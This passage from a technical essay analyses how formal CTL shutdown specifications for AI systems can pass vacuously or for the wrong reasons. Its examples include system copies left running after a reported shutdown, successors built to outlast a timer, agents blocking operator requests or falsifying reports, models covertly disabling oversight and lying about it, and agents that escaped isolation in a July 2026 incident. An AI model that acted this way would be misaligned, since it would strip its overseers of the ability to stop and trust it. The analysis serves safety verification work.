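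A definition that is too narrow can make the specification fail for a good system, and people look for the cause of a failure, whereas one that is too broad can only add passes, which people are less likely to investigate. A team with a failed proof can repair the system or add another case to the definition. Adding cases never breaks anything that already passed, and adding enough of them always makes the proof succeed. A language model that may revise a specification until its proof succeeds can do the same.

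Formulas in which p occurs negatively as well as positively can detect some overly broad definitions. One is AG(p → AX p), which requires the system to stay off once it is off. If a modeller adds s0 to the intervention states of Model B, AG EF p still passes, but AG(p → AX p) fails because s0 leads to s1, which is not an intervention state. However, AG(p → AX p) passes again if p is true in every state.

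### One label per terminal component

Widening the definition of intervention states very slightly can be enough for a pass. How much widening is needed depends on the model's terminal components. A terminal component is a set of states that can all reach one another and that a run never leaves once it enters. A state whose only transition is to itself is a terminal component on its own.

In a finite model, AG EF p is true exactly if every reachable terminal component contains a p-state. The proof has two halves.

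1. Suppose AG EF p is true, and pick any state in a reachable terminal component. Some path from that state leads to a p-state. No path leaves the component, so the p-state is inside it.
2. Suppose every reachable terminal component contains a p-state, and start from any reachable state s. If s can reach a state with no way back to s, move there. Each such move shrinks the set of states still within reach, because s drops out of it. In a finite model the moves must come to an end, at a state u that can be reached again from everywhere it leads. The states within reach of u then form a terminal component. It contains a p-state, which u can reach, and therefore so can s.

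The second half requires a finite model. A counter that increases by one without bound never returns to an earlier value, so it has no terminal components. The condition then holds for any p, but AG EF p is false if p is true in no state.

For the three models, the condition gives the same results as the calculation by hand:

| Model | Reachable terminal components | Components with an off-state | AG EF off |
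|---|---|---|---|
| A | {s2} and {s5} | {s2} | false |
| B | {s2} | {s2} | true |
| C | {s2} and {s3, s4} | {s2} | false |

In Model A, mislabeling s5 alone makes the specification pass, whereas mislabeling s0, s1, s3 and s4 does not, because {s5} would still contain no intervention state. The result therefore depends on where the errors are. A world model with ten million states could pass because of a single bad label if only one of its terminal components lacks a genuine intervention state.

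Systems that can restart are more exposed to this problem. If we add a transition s2→s0 to Model B, the states s0, s1 and s2 can all reach one another and form one terminal component. AG EF p is then true if p holds in any one of them, even if that state is s1, where a request has arrived but the system is still working.

Some theoretical work on reinforcement learning represents shutdown as a state with no outgoing transitions, which in a Kripke structure means a state that leads only to itself. Both s2 and s5 fit this description, although a copy of the system is acting in s5. Under this definition, AG EF p holds in Model A and in any finite model whose terminal components are all single states, whatever happens in those states. It fails in Model C only because the disconnected system alternates between two states.

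### A definition that includes the operator's screen

Suppose a team wants human override to count as well as shutdown. Its engineers reason that an operator with a working screen is in a position to intervene, so they define

interv := ack or console

where *console* is a new label meaning that the operator's screen is on. The screen is on in all six states, including s5, where nobody can stop the copy. AG EF interv therefore passes in Models A, B and C, although AG EF off fails in A and C.

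If the team checks *interv* as a single proposition, the check replaces it with *false*, gets AG EF false, and reports the pass as non-vacuous. The result changes if the engineers write out the definition first and test its two leaves separately:

| Replacement | Formula to check | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| interv by false | AG EF false | false | false | false |
| ack by false | AG EF console | true | true | true |
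| console by false | AG EF ack | true | true | false |

The second row shows the mistake. The specification would pass even if the shutdown routine never reported success, because AG EF console is true in all three models. This formula means that the operator's screen can always be on at some later point, which is not an acceptable shutdown guarantee.

The third row is harder to interpret. In Model C, AG EF ack fails, so *console* is essential to the pass. In Models A and B, AG EF ack passes, so each leaf is redundant as long as the other remains, and the check issues two warnings. The pass is warranted in Model B but not in Model A. Model A has a separate fault, though, because its *ack* label is narrow but wrong, and is true in s5 as well as in s2.

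Writing out the definition matters because, as Gurfinkel and Chechik proved, a formula is vacuous in a compound part exactly when all the atomic propositions in that part can be replaced simultaneously. Testing *interv* as a whole removes both *ack* and *console*, so any passing AG EF interv then fails. Testing each proposition separately removes one and keeps the other. Purandare and Somenzi found the overflow bug in their multiplier the same way.

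If a modeller had put the label *interv* directly on all six states, there would be no definition to write out, so the formula would contain nothing smaller than *interv* to replace. Directly testing whether p is true in every reachable state, AG p, would find that error.

The other form of specification, AG(req → AF interv), passes in all three models because *interv* is already true when a request arrives. Replacing *req* with *true* gives AG AF interv, which also passes, so the condition is redundant under the check because the system reaches an "intervention state" whether or not anyone requests one. Beer and colleagues' narrower test misses this because it replaces only *interv*. This gives AG(not req), which fails because a request can arrive in s1.

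The warning about *req* appears only if the definition is broad enough to hold when nobody has made a request. Suppose the screen sleeps in s0 and is on in every other state. AG(req → AF interv) still passes, since a request wakes the screen. But AG AF interv now fails, because the system can stay in s0 forever with the screen asleep. Both replacements fail, so the check gives no warning. Only writing out the definition reveals the problem, because AG(req → AF console) passes.

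### Warnings about a sound specification

The leaf check can also issue warnings when nothing is wrong. Suppose the operator in Model B can restart the system after a shutdown (s2→s0), and we add a state s6, with transitions s0→s6 and s6→s0, in which the operator has put the task on hold. The system still answers status queries in s6, so s6 is labelled both *run* and *paused*. The operator can now pause the system or shut it down completely from every state, so AG EF(off or paused) passes.

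Replacing *off* with *false* gives AG EF paused, and replacing *paused* with *false* gives AG EF off. Both are true, so the check reports the formula as vacuous in each proposition, although both interventions are genuine and available. Gurfinkel and Chechik describe the same pattern in a four-state example, where one branch leads to a state with *a* and another to a state with *b*. EF(a or b) is vacuous in *a* and in *b* separately, but it becomes false if both are replaced with *false*.

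They introduced mutual vacuity to separate these cases. A formula is mutually vacuous in several parts if it stays true no matter what replaces them all at once. For parts with positive polarity, it is enough to check that the formula stays true when all of them are replaced with *false*. Their algorithm finds the largest sets of propositions that can be replaced together without making the formula false. For AG EF(off or paused) in the extended Model B, it would return *off* alone and *paused* alone, but not the pair.

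This distinction is more useful for the form with a request. If *off* and *paused* are mutually vacuous in AG(req → AF(off or paused)), no request ever arrives. If either can be removed but not both, requests do arrive, and either response alone is enough to satisfy the formula. An ordinary vacuity check would report both *off* and *paused* as vacuous in either case.

For n propositions, the search can take up to 3^n model-checking runs, because each proposition can stay unchanged, become *true* or become *false*. The limit is 81 runs for a definition with four cases and about 280 billion for the multiplier formula, which has 24 leaves. Gurfinkel and Chechik expected a model checker that calculates directly with many truth values to be feasible where separate runs are not.

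Mutual vacuity can't determine whether a case belongs in the definition. It gives the same result for "ack or console" in Model A and "off or paused" in the extended Model B: either disjunct can be dropped, but not both. The engineers still have to read the remaining formulas, AG EF console and AG EF paused, and decide whether they would accept each as a specification.

Chockler, Gurfinkel and Strichman (2013), in *Beyond vacuity*, start from an LTL formula in which negations apply only to single propositions. They produce stronger versions of it by replacing some of the propositions or their negations with *false*. Their method then finds the strongest formula that the model satisfies among all the combinations of these versions, so the result is at least as strong as anything vacuity or mutual vacuity can provide.

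AG EF p has no LTL equivalent, so the method doesn't apply to it directly. With two cases, though, an engineer can follow the same idea by hand, by checking each case alone and joining the ones that pass with "and":

- In the extended Model B, the result is "AG EF off and AG EF paused", which is a better specification than the original.
- In Model A with the screen, it is "AG EF ack and AG EF console".
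- In Model C with the screen, only AG EF console is left, so the proof was about a screen.

### "Or" where the writer meant "and"

People who set rules for AI agents often want more than an off switch. By one current account of interruptibility, human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent can't tamper with the means of doing so. An engineer who turns the first part of this into a single proposition might write

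AG EF(paused or redirected or stopped or reversed).

This formula holds if at least one of the four remains possible from each state. An agent that operators can always redirect but never stop would satisfy it.

The mistake is easy to make because, in ordinary English, "operators can pause or stop the agent" normally means that both options are available. Similarly, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button, and the natural reading gives them both options. In CTL, however, EF(paused or stopped) is true even if only one of those states is reachable.

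Replacing every "or" with "and" inside the brackets doesn't work either. AG EF(paused and redirected and stopped and reversed) requires a single state in which all four hold, and a stopped agent is not also working on its new instructions. The formula fails in any model with sensible labels, and an engineer in a hurry might then change "and" back to "or" and get a pass. The four abilities need separate path operators:

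AG(run → (EF paused and EF redirected and EF stopped and EF reversed)).

The condition *run* is there because a system that is off for good can't be paused.

The leaf check is misleading for this mistake. AG EF(a or b) is vacuous in *b* exactly when AG EF a holds, and vacuous in *a* exactly when AG EF b holds. If an engineer wrote "or" but wanted both abilities from every state, two warnings are the desired result, because together they prove that both are available.

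The vacuity check may give no warning about a bad system. Suppose that a request in s4 of Model C makes the disconnected system switch to another task without ever stopping, and that the modeller labels s4 *redirected*. AG EF(off or redirected) then passes, because {s2} contains an off-state and {s3, s4} contains a redirected state. AG EF off fails because of {s3, s4}, and AG EF redirected fails because of {s2}. Both leaves are essential, so the check reports a non-vacuous pass for a system that nobody can turn off once the switch is disconnected. Looking for the strongest passing formula doesn't help, because removing either leaf makes the formula fail.

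A longer list of interventions makes an overly broad definition more likely. Some AI agent designs respond to faults in stages, from limiting the rate of tool calls, to isolating sensitive resources, to a final kill switch. Staging the response is reasonable, but if the specification counts every stage equally as an intervention state, an agent that operators can only slow down will satisfy it.

### The end of an episode

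Reinforcement learning often divides a system's experience into episodes. An episode ends when the system completes its task or runs out of time, and the training software then resets the environment and starts another. In a world model taken from such a setup, the last state is already labelled *done*, and a modeller may count it as shutdown.

One comment on the forum thread *EJT's Shortform* proposes this identification as a training method. Submitting an answer would itself be the shutdown, and exceeding the time limit would also be a shutdown, but with negative reward. The comment compares this to real-time control systems, where a hardware timer can reset the processor if the software has not decided by its deadline. If submission really ends the process, *done* is an accurate label for "off".

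Counting the end of an episode as an intervention state is inaccurate if the episode ends only in the training software's records. Suppose every run of Model C stops after 100 steps, when the software records *done* but the process keeps running and waits for its next episode. If an intervention state is defined as "off or done", then AG EF(off or done) and AG(req → AF(off or done)) both pass, because every path reaches *done*, even though the system can ignore requests for the rest of the episode once the switch is disabled. Both formulas would pass with any shutdown mechanism, or without one.

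The vacuity check does produce warnings for this definition. Replacing *req* with *true* gives AG AF(off or done), which still holds, so the check reports the request as redundant. The specification also passes when *false* replaces *off*. Both warnings occur because the time limit alone is enough to satisfy the specification.

### A shutdown timer

The same warning about *req* can appear when the design is working as intended. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple proposes a shutdown timer instead of a shutdown button. The system would stop after a fixed period, and people could change course before starting it again. A short period also limits the system's incentive to acquire general-purpose power, because the benefits would have to arrive before the deadline.

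A large penalty for still running at the deadline can give an agent a reason to respect the timer. Suppose the task can earn between 0 and 10 in total and the penalty is 1,000. An agent that fails to shut down in time with probability q can expect at most 10 − 1,000q, while an agent that is certain to shut down in time earns at least 0. If certain shutdown is possible, the best agent therefore misses the deadline with a probability of at most 1 percent. The deadline arrives whatever the agent does, so there is no button press for it to prevent or provoke.

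Model B can represent a timer if the self-loop s0→s0 is replaced with s0→s2. The system then works for one step and either turns off or receives a request and then turns off. AG(req → AF off) passes vacuously in *req*, as it does in Model B without s0→s0. Here the vacuity warning does not indicate an error, because the designers wanted the system to shut down without a request. They can state that property directly as AG AF off.

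The timer does not make the system responsive to requests. Before the deadline, an agent with this penalty can still have a reason to prevent an early shutdown, since it would lose the remaining reward. AG(req → AF off) can't detect such resistance, because the timer eventually turns the system off anyway. The stricter formula AG(req → AX off) can detect it by requiring shutdown at the step after a request. This formula passes in the model with the timer, while AG AX off, which drops the condition, fails because s0 can lead to s1. The pass is therefore not vacuous in *req*. If the system instead kept working for one more step after a request and the timer then stopped it, AG(req → AF off) would still pass but AG(req → AX off) would fail.

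The definition of "off" also affects whether a timer achieves the shutdown that AG AF off is meant to guarantee. A laundry-folding robot with ten minutes left on its timer might build a successor without a timer if another agent would help with the laundry now in exchange for the successor's work later. If "off" covers only the original robot, it would then be true at the deadline even though the successor was still running, like the copy in s5.

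## Intervention states defined by commands, messages and status flags

A narrow definition of an intervention state can also be wrong. Engineers who distrust broad definitions may instead pick one precise signal, such as the shutdown command, the shutdown routine's return value, or a process's "stopped" status in a monitoring tool. These are signs of shutdown, but the operator wants the system's activity to end. If a sign can appear while the activity continues, a proof about the sign can succeed in a model where nobody can stop the system.

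### A proof about the acknowledgement

In Model A, *ack* is such a sign because it is true in s5, where a copy of the system still acts, as well as in s2. Suppose the engineers define an intervention state as any state where *ack* is true.

AG EF ack then holds, because the terminal components of Model A are {s2} and {s5}, and *ack* is true in both. AG(req → AF ack) holds as well, because s1 leads only to s2 and s4 leads only to s5. The vacuity check gives no warning for either formula:

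| Original formula | Replacement | Formula to check | Result in Model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG EF ack | ack by false | AG EF false | false |
| AG(req → AF ack) | req by true | AG AF ack | false |
| AG(req → AF ack) | ack by false | AG(not req) | false |

These results are correct. Requests do arrive in Model A, the routine answers each of them, and it reports nothing if no request arrives.

The checks that help with broad definitions don't help here. Writing out the definition changes nothing because *ack* is already a single proposition. AG ack fails, so the label is not true everywhere. AG(ack → AX ack) can expose a working state among the intervention states when it fails, but here it passes because s2 and s5 each lead only to themselves.

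The example run doesn't reveal the problem either. Many model checkers return a shortest counterexample, and for AG(not req) that is the step from s0 to s1, which continues to s2. An engineer who reads it sees a request followed by a real shutdown. The run through s3 and s4 to s5 is one step longer, and even if the tool returned it, a printout of only *req* and *ack* would show a request followed by a report of success.

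The label does detect some faults, such as the one in Model C. There the disconnected system ignores requests and the routine never reports success, so both formulas correctly fail. A label *sent*, meaning only that the control software has sent the shutdown command, would miss even this fault. Suppose *sent* is true in s1, s2 and s4 of Model C. Then AG EF sent and AG(req → AF sent) both pass, although the disconnected system goes back to work after every command.

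A "stopped" status is stronger evidence of shutdown than a shutdown command, but it usually covers one process on one computer. Jobs that the process started earlier, or a copy of it on another machine, can keep running without changing the status.

The label's reliability also depends on what can write to the signal. If the system under control can set *ack* itself, the label is only as reliable as that system. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies provide for stopping machines, cites experiments in which AI models covertly disabled their oversight mechanisms and denied it when questioned.

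### When the model has no variable for the difference

Anyone who compares *ack* with *run* in Model A can find the error, because both are true in s5. That comparison requires a model that contains *run*. Suppose instead that a modeller works from the log of the shutdown service, which records requests and acknowledgements and nothing else. The labels *run* and *cut* disappear, and the six states fall into three pairs that the log cannot tell apart:

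| Merged state | States of Model A | Labels | Next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| t0 | s0, s3 | none | t0, t1 |
| t1 | s1, s4 | req | t2 |
| t2 | s2, s5 | ack | t2 |

Within each pair, the two states have the same labels and can make the same moves from one pair to another. The three-state model is therefore bisimilar to Model A with respect to *req* and *ack*. It also has exactly the same structure as Model B. So any CTL* formula about requests and acknowledgements is true in Model A, where the system may lose its switch and leave a copy running, if and only if it is true in Model B, where shutdown always works.

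If this modeller wants a proposition called *off*, the only candidate is *ack*, so the two label the same states by definition. AG(ack → off), which fails in s5 of Model A, then always holds and can no longer expose the error. Repairing the model requires another variable whose value comes from somewhere other than the shutdown service. Adding states or lengthening the formula would not be enough.

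*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi, gives an agent a separate penalty for changing whether its off switch works. An earlier version of the paper had a similar flaw in its definition of a functional switch. It defined the shutdown states as all the states that the OFF command leads to, whether the agent issues the command or waits for a human to issue it. It then called the switch functional in a state if a human's OFF command leads from there to a shutdown state. This is true of every state by definition, so the penalty was always zero, even for the action that disables the switch. The paper's result that the agent waits for human approval still holds because it relies on a different reward.

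In the version published in February 2026, the state has a separate variable for whether the agent is on or off, and a shutdown state is one in which this variable is OFF. An OFF command that leaves the agent on now counts as a failure. A modeller still has to decide what the variable represents in the real world, for example whether it is OFF when the original agent has stopped but a copy is still running. The paper covers the agents that an agent creates in a separate requirement.

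### Designations

Requirements engineering, the work of deciding what a system should achieve before anyone builds it, has a theory of this problem, much of it from Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave. In *From Worlds to Machines*, Axel van Lamsweerde explains Jackson's ideas using the example of an automatic car handbrake.

Some facts belong only to the world, such as the driver's wish to start, and others only to the machine, such as an internal error code. The facts they share form the interface, which here consists of a motor-speed variable that the controller reads and a brake variable that it sets. A requirement is a statement about the world, and a specification, in Jackson's sense, is a statement about the interface that the machine can satisfy on its own. Connecting the two requires an assumption about how the interface relates to the world.

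| | Handbrake | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | If the motor speeds up, the brake releases. | After a request, all the system's activity ends. |
| Specification | If the speed variable is "up", the brake variable is "off". | After a request, the routine reports success. |
| Connecting assumption | The variables match the motor and the brake. | If the routine reports success, all activity has ended. |

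In the shutdown column, the CTL requirement AG(req → AF off) follows from the specification AG(req → AF ack) and the assumption AG(ack → off). Model A satisfies the specification but not the assumption, so we can't infer whether it meets the requirement.

Zave describes the framework that she and Jackson published in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997) as setting minimum standards for what a requirements language should represent. In her summary, the environment is "the only thing" when it comes to requirements. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page that draws on the same paper, distinguishes two ways of giving a formal term its meaning:

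- A definition is a formal description of a term by means of other terms. "Off means not run" is a definition.
- A designation is an informal description of what a basic term refers to in the environment. "*Run* means that the system, or a copy of it, is acting" is a designation.

Chains of definitions must end in designated terms. A model checker can expand a definition, but it can't process a designation, because a designation relates a symbol to something outside the model. Vacuity checks have the same limit, since they replace a proposition with other sets of states in the same model.

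A small change to a designation can reverse a result. Suppose the modeller of Model A takes *run* to mean that the original process is acting. The copy in s5 no longer counts, so *run* becomes false there and *off* becomes true. Model A now satisfies both AG EF off and AG(req → AF off), although the formulas, the transitions and the definition of *off* are unchanged.

A more careful designation might be "*run* is true if any process that executes the system's weights, or any process that such a process has started, is active on any computer." (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.) This covers copies and background jobs. It still leaves out a successor the system has trained with different weights, and an agent elsewhere that has agreed to finish the system's work. A reader can notice these gaps by reading the designation, but not from a label named *off*.

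Van Lamsweerde considers designations a neglected part of formalisation and compares them to interpretations in classical logic, which assign objects to symbols. Designations are meant to make different people read the same formula in the same way. He also separates assumptions by how they can fail, into natural laws, hypotheses about conditions that usually hold, and expectations about what people will do. The claim that a successful return value means all activity has ended is a hypothesis, and a capable system might be able to make it false.

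The handbrake also shows how a sensible proxy can fail. The controller can't observe whether the driver wants to start, so it uses the motor's speed. But the motor also speeds up when the air conditioner starts, so under the rule in the table, turning on the air conditioner in a parked car would release the brake. The engineers would not find this by studying the brake controller alone, so van Lamsweerde includes air conditioning among the things they have to examine.

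### "On the ground" at Warsaw

A proxy for a simple physical fact played a part in a fatal accident on 14 September 1993, when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw. The aircraft's systems had to establish that it was on the ground before they would let the pilots use equipment that is dangerous in flight. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions:

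- The ground spoilers, panels on the wings that help to slow the aircraft after landing, extended if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed or if the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots. Compressing one shock absorber took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms.
- The engines' reverse thrust needed compressed shock absorbers on both sides, and wheel speed could not replace this condition.
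- The wheel brakes used neither of these conditions and had a separate threshold for wheel speed.

The crew had added speed because of reported windshear, and the aircraft came down in heavy rain with a strong tailwind. It was banking slightly to the right, and its right landing gear touched the runway 770 metres from the start, at a ground speed of 170 knots. The recorder registered the left landing gear touching down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres, and the systems did not release the spoilers and reverse thrust until then. According to RVS's *The A320 Accident in Warsaw*, the wheel brakes became effective 13 seconds after touchdown. The aircraft left the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and one of the pilots and a passenger died.

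For those nine seconds the computed label was false while the right wheels were on the runway. This is the opposite of the error in s5, where *ack* is true and the fact it stands for is false. The label was wrong about the aircraft as a whole if "on the ground" means that some main wheel has touched the runway. It may have been right if the phrase means that both landing gears carry the aircraft's weight, because the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw attributes the delay to the left leg's lack of compression and doesn't settle when the left wheels first touched. The investigators thought the crew had the false impression that both sides had touched down.

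The spoilers and reversers did what their conditions specified. A proof that the spoilers extend whenever the pilots have selected them and the label is true would have been valid throughout the accident but would have given no warning of the delay.

Requiring more evidence before setting a label makes it less likely to be set wrongly but more likely to be missing when it should be set. Strict conditions are usually better for a shutdown flag, because an operator who wrongly believes that the system is still running loses some time, while one who wrongly believes that it is off may stop trying to contain it. But strictness becomes dangerous when another safety measure waits for the label, as happened at Warsaw. A backup controller that takes over only once *off* is true would be delayed in the same way.

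### Propositions chosen by name

A language model that translates an English requirement into temporal logic has to choose both the right operators and the right propositions. Given the requirement "The operator can always turn the system off" and software variables called *shutdown_request*, *shutdown_complete* and *power_draw*, it could produce AG EF *shutdown_complete*. The operators are correct and the variable's name fits the requirement, but the variable is this system's version of *ack*.

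Tests of the translation can easily miss the mistake. One test compares the formula's structure with that of a reference formula, and here the structures are identical. Another checks whether the two formulas give the same results on sample models. In Models B and C, *ack* and *off* are each true only in state s2, so AG EF ack and AG EF off give the same result on each model. The formulas give different results only on Model A, which has a state where *ack* is true but *off* is false.

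Results from chip design are a poor guide to this problem. In the LASA experiments, GPT-4o wrote properties about the signals of a circuit. A counter mentioned in such a property is part of the design that the model checker examines. But no variable in an AI system's software records whether every copy of the system has stopped. Even a translator that mapped words to variable names perfectly would still have to detect that the right variable is missing.

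### Official definitions of stopping

Engineers could look for a ready-made designation in standards and laws, but AI law contains few. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven.

Machine safety standards define stopping more exactly. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the actuators, the parts that move the machine. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so a machine at a standstill that still has power doesn't count as stopped in an emergency, even though an observer would see no difference.

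This definition works well because an engineer can measure whether an actuator has power. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is power to the processors it runs on, but the agent also acts through accounts, networks and other people's computers. Cutting power to the original server would be a category 0 stop for that server but would leave the copy in s5 running elsewhere.

The stop-button clause in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires that the system "come to a halt in a safe state". Perez points out that the Act does not specify who may stop the system, when they may stop it, or what counts as a safe state. The phrase sets two conditions, since a system can halt in an unsafe state. An abrupt stop in a process plant can cause the release of material it was meant to prevent. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records could leave them unusable. A specification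 based on Article 14 would need something like AG EF(off and safe), with a designation for each word, but Model A has no label for *safe*.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The bill defined this as stopping the model's training and the operation of the model and its derivatives, as far as the developer controls them. To express this in Model A, a modeller would split *run* into *run_dev*, for activity that the developer controls, and *run_ext*, for all other activity. Full shutdown then means "not run_dev". If the copy in s5 is on someone else's server, s5 counts as a full shutdown even while the copy acts.

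Limiting shutdown to copies the developer controls is reasonable as a legal duty, because a developer can't be expected to switch off a copy that someone else has downloaded and runs. The limit is less suitable as the definition of *off* in a safety proof, because a system that copied itself out of the developer's reach would make the formal shutdown condition easier to meet.

Perez suggests looking at where a model's output becomes an action. When a language model is used to send an email, it only produces text requesting the email, and an ordinary program with access to the account sends it. People can stop that program by revoking its credentials, closing the account or cutting the connection, whatever the model produces. An engineer can therefore check whether "this agent has no valid credentials" is true. But that statement covers only one point, and Perez warns that a stop there may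 leave activity running elsewhere.

An incident in July 2026 illustrates the difference. During an internal test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face ended the attack before it knew who was responsible. Four days later, OpenAI identified the agents as its own. Hugging Face's staff could establish that the activity on their own systems had ended, but not that the agents were off.

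### A certificate that assumes HALT works

A recent safety certificate for AI agents shows how an assumption about stopping enters a proof. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, designed a filter that sits between an agent and its tools and blocks some of its calls. They build the certificate in four steps:

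1. Engineers choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent may write files. The values of these facts make up the state, which replaces the agent's full transcript.
2. For each state and each type of tool call, logs of past runs give an estimate of the probabilities of the next state, with a margin of error.
3. An algorithm computes the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of calls. It assumes the worst agent that the filter would permit and the worst probabilities that the margins of error allow.
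4. If this bound is too high, the algorithm forbids further calls until it is low enough.

One of the calls is HALT, which hands control to a human and ends the episode. Baheri and Wei assume that from any state that is neither unsafe nor already halted, HALT leads with probability 1 to a safe state that the system never leaves. The filter must also permit HALT everywhere. If *halted* labels that safe state, AG(not unsafe → EX halted) is therefore true in every model built this way, whatever the logs contain. Because HALT has only one possible successor, the method treats its outcome as known and gives it no margin of error.

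Baheri and Wei explicitly list this as one of four assumptions. Their theorem concerns the risk of irreversible harm during a task, not shutdown. The other assumptions are that the next state depends only on the present state and the call, that harm cannot be undone, and that the environment responds in the same way whichever agent makes the call. Engineers must also have listed every possible outcome of each call. Under these conditions, the theorem establishes, at a chosen confidence level, that the probability of any agent behind the filter reaching an unsafe state is at most the computed value. The filter therefore doesn't need a new certificate when a company replaces its language model.

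In tests, seven agents, six of them built on small language models, completed 1,050 episodes behind the filter without reaching an unsafe state. Without the filter, between zero and 84.7 percent of each agent's episodes were unsafe. In one case, hidden instructions to delete and send out files succeeded in 31 of 39 attacked episodes without the filter and in none with it.

The bound on harm holds under a weaker assumption about HALT. If HALT sometimes fails and leaves the agent in the same state, still behind the filter, the bound doesn't change, because an agent with one fewer call left is no more likely to cause harm than before. The bound can fail if HALT itself does damage, or if something keeps acting where the filter can't block it, such as a background job that survives HALT and makes its own calls. This job corresponds to the copy in s5.

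Anyone who wanted to use the certificate as evidence about shutdown would have to test HALT like any other call. Baheri and Wei's own formula shows how much data this would take. For a call with k possible outcomes and n logged uses, in a model with R uncertain combinations of state and call, the margin of error at confidence 1 − δ is

β = √((2/n) · ln((2^k − 2) · R/δ)).

A probability of up to β/2 can move from one outcome to another. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that HALT can only succeed or fail, and that it has succeeded in all 1,000 logged uses from some state. With R = 100 and δ = 0.05, β is about 0.129, so the data would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 6.4 percent. After 10,000 successes, that limit would fall to 2 percent. Whoever recorded these successes would have needed a better sign of success than the message HALT returned.

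Logs can sometimes show that a model lacks a variable. Baheri and Wei tested whether the next state depended on earlier states as well as the present one, which it shouldn't if the chosen facts are sufficient. When they deleted the fact recording whether the agent had received confirmation, the test rejected four of the seven combinations of state and call it could examine. But the test would not reject the three-state version of Model A. After an acknowledgement, that model stays in t2 whether or not a copy is running, so earlier states make no difference to what the log records next. Baheri and Wei note that passing the test does not prove that a set of facts is sufficient.

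### Limits on predicting a modified agent

A model with the right variables must still match the system's actual program, and no method can check this for every program. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that no algorithm can determine, for every agent that an attacker has arbitrarily modified, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever finish, which no algorithm can solve in general.

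Arguments of this type usually start with an arbitrary program P and an agent that obeys shutdown requests while running P in the background, one step at a time. The agent disables its off switch if P finishes, so it violates corrigibility at some point if and only if P finishes. An algorithm that could determine whether any given agent ever violates corrigibility could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

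A model checker still always gives an answer for Models A, B and C, because they have finitely many states. The difficulty comes earlier, in justifying the claim that a finite model includes everything a particular program can do. In the example, leaving out the transition s0→s3 is correct if and only if P never finishes.

The paper also finds that the question is decidable when it covers only a fixed number of steps. A randomized algorithm can then certify safety in a reasonable time, and the agent's owner can convince an outsider of the result with a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing else about the agent. AG EF off has no time limit, so a certificate for a fixed number of steps proves less than the formula requires.

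The impossibility applies to a method that must work for every agent. Developers can restrict themselves to programs they can analyse. They can also use a means of shutdown that doesn't depend on predicting the program, since cutting a processor's power stops P whether or not P would have finished. The power cut may not be enough, though, if the agent can act beforehand, for example by copying itself.

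### Are useful shutdown specifications feasible?

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI argue that specifications like these are either trivial or infeasible, and that mathematics helps least with the most uncertain parts of the problem. A formula about *ack* is easy to write and prove, but it concerns a return value. It would be worth proving that all the system's activity has ended, but this requires a model of every computer that might hold a copy and every person or program that might continue the work. Nobody has such a model, and if someone built one, nobody could confirm that its labels were correct.

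Defenders reply that the model doesn't have to describe everything. Dalrymple and colleagues hold that it needs only enough detail to express one limited property, and Ammann wants people to audit the specifications and assumptions that the proofs depend on. Defenders can also point out that testing doesn't avoid the problem, because a tester who presses the button and reads "shutdown complete" relies on the same return value.

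The critics are right about *ack*, and about any proposition meant to cover every copy anywhere, since no instrument measures that. But some propositions fall between these two, such as "No processor in this building has power", which has a clear designation and which an engineer can verify with a meter. If no copy has ever left the building, this proposition implies that the system is off. The specification can therefore have two parts, AG EF unpowered and AG(not copied_out), where *copied_out* means that the system's weights, or a successor it has created, are on a computer outside the building.

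Splitting the specification makes the difficult assumption explicit and gives engineers something to monitor, such as traffic leaving the building, but it doesn't make the assumption true. A proof of AG(not copied_out) applies to the real system only if the model includes every route out of the building, including routes the designers didn't intend. OpenAI's agents were also supposed to be isolated in July 2026, and a model that assumed they were would have passed the check.

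## Requests and shutdown paths outside the operator's control

A shutdown specification can pass for the wrong reason even if *off* is true only in states where nothing is acting. In Model C, the system ignores every request once its switch is disconnected, and both forms of the specification fail, as they should. Each change in the table below makes one of them pass, although the operator still can't stop the disconnected system.

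| Change to Model C | AG EF off | AG(req → AF off) |
|---|---|---|
| None | false | false |
| Requests can't arrive (remove s0→s1 and s3→s4) | false | true |
| The agent can shut itself down (add s3→s2) | true | false |
| The system may crash (add s3→s2 and s4→s2, each with probability 0.001 per step) | true | false |
| The model omits *cut* (merge s0 with s3 and s1 with s4) | true | false |

No single change makes both formulas pass, so it is worth checking both. But the first two changes together make both pass. If no request can arrive and the agent can shut itself down when it chooses, both formulas are true even though nobody else can turn the system off.

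### Prevented requests

Without the transitions s0→s1 and s3→s4, AG(req → AF off) passes by antecedent failure, and the vacuity check reports this because AG(not req) holds. In a shutdown model, the requests may be missing because the agent prevents them, for example by blocking the operator's messages or by falsifying its reports so the operator sees no reason to intervene. An engineer who verifies chips might instead conclude that the modelled environment is incomplete and add the missing requests, which could hide the failure that the specification should exclude.

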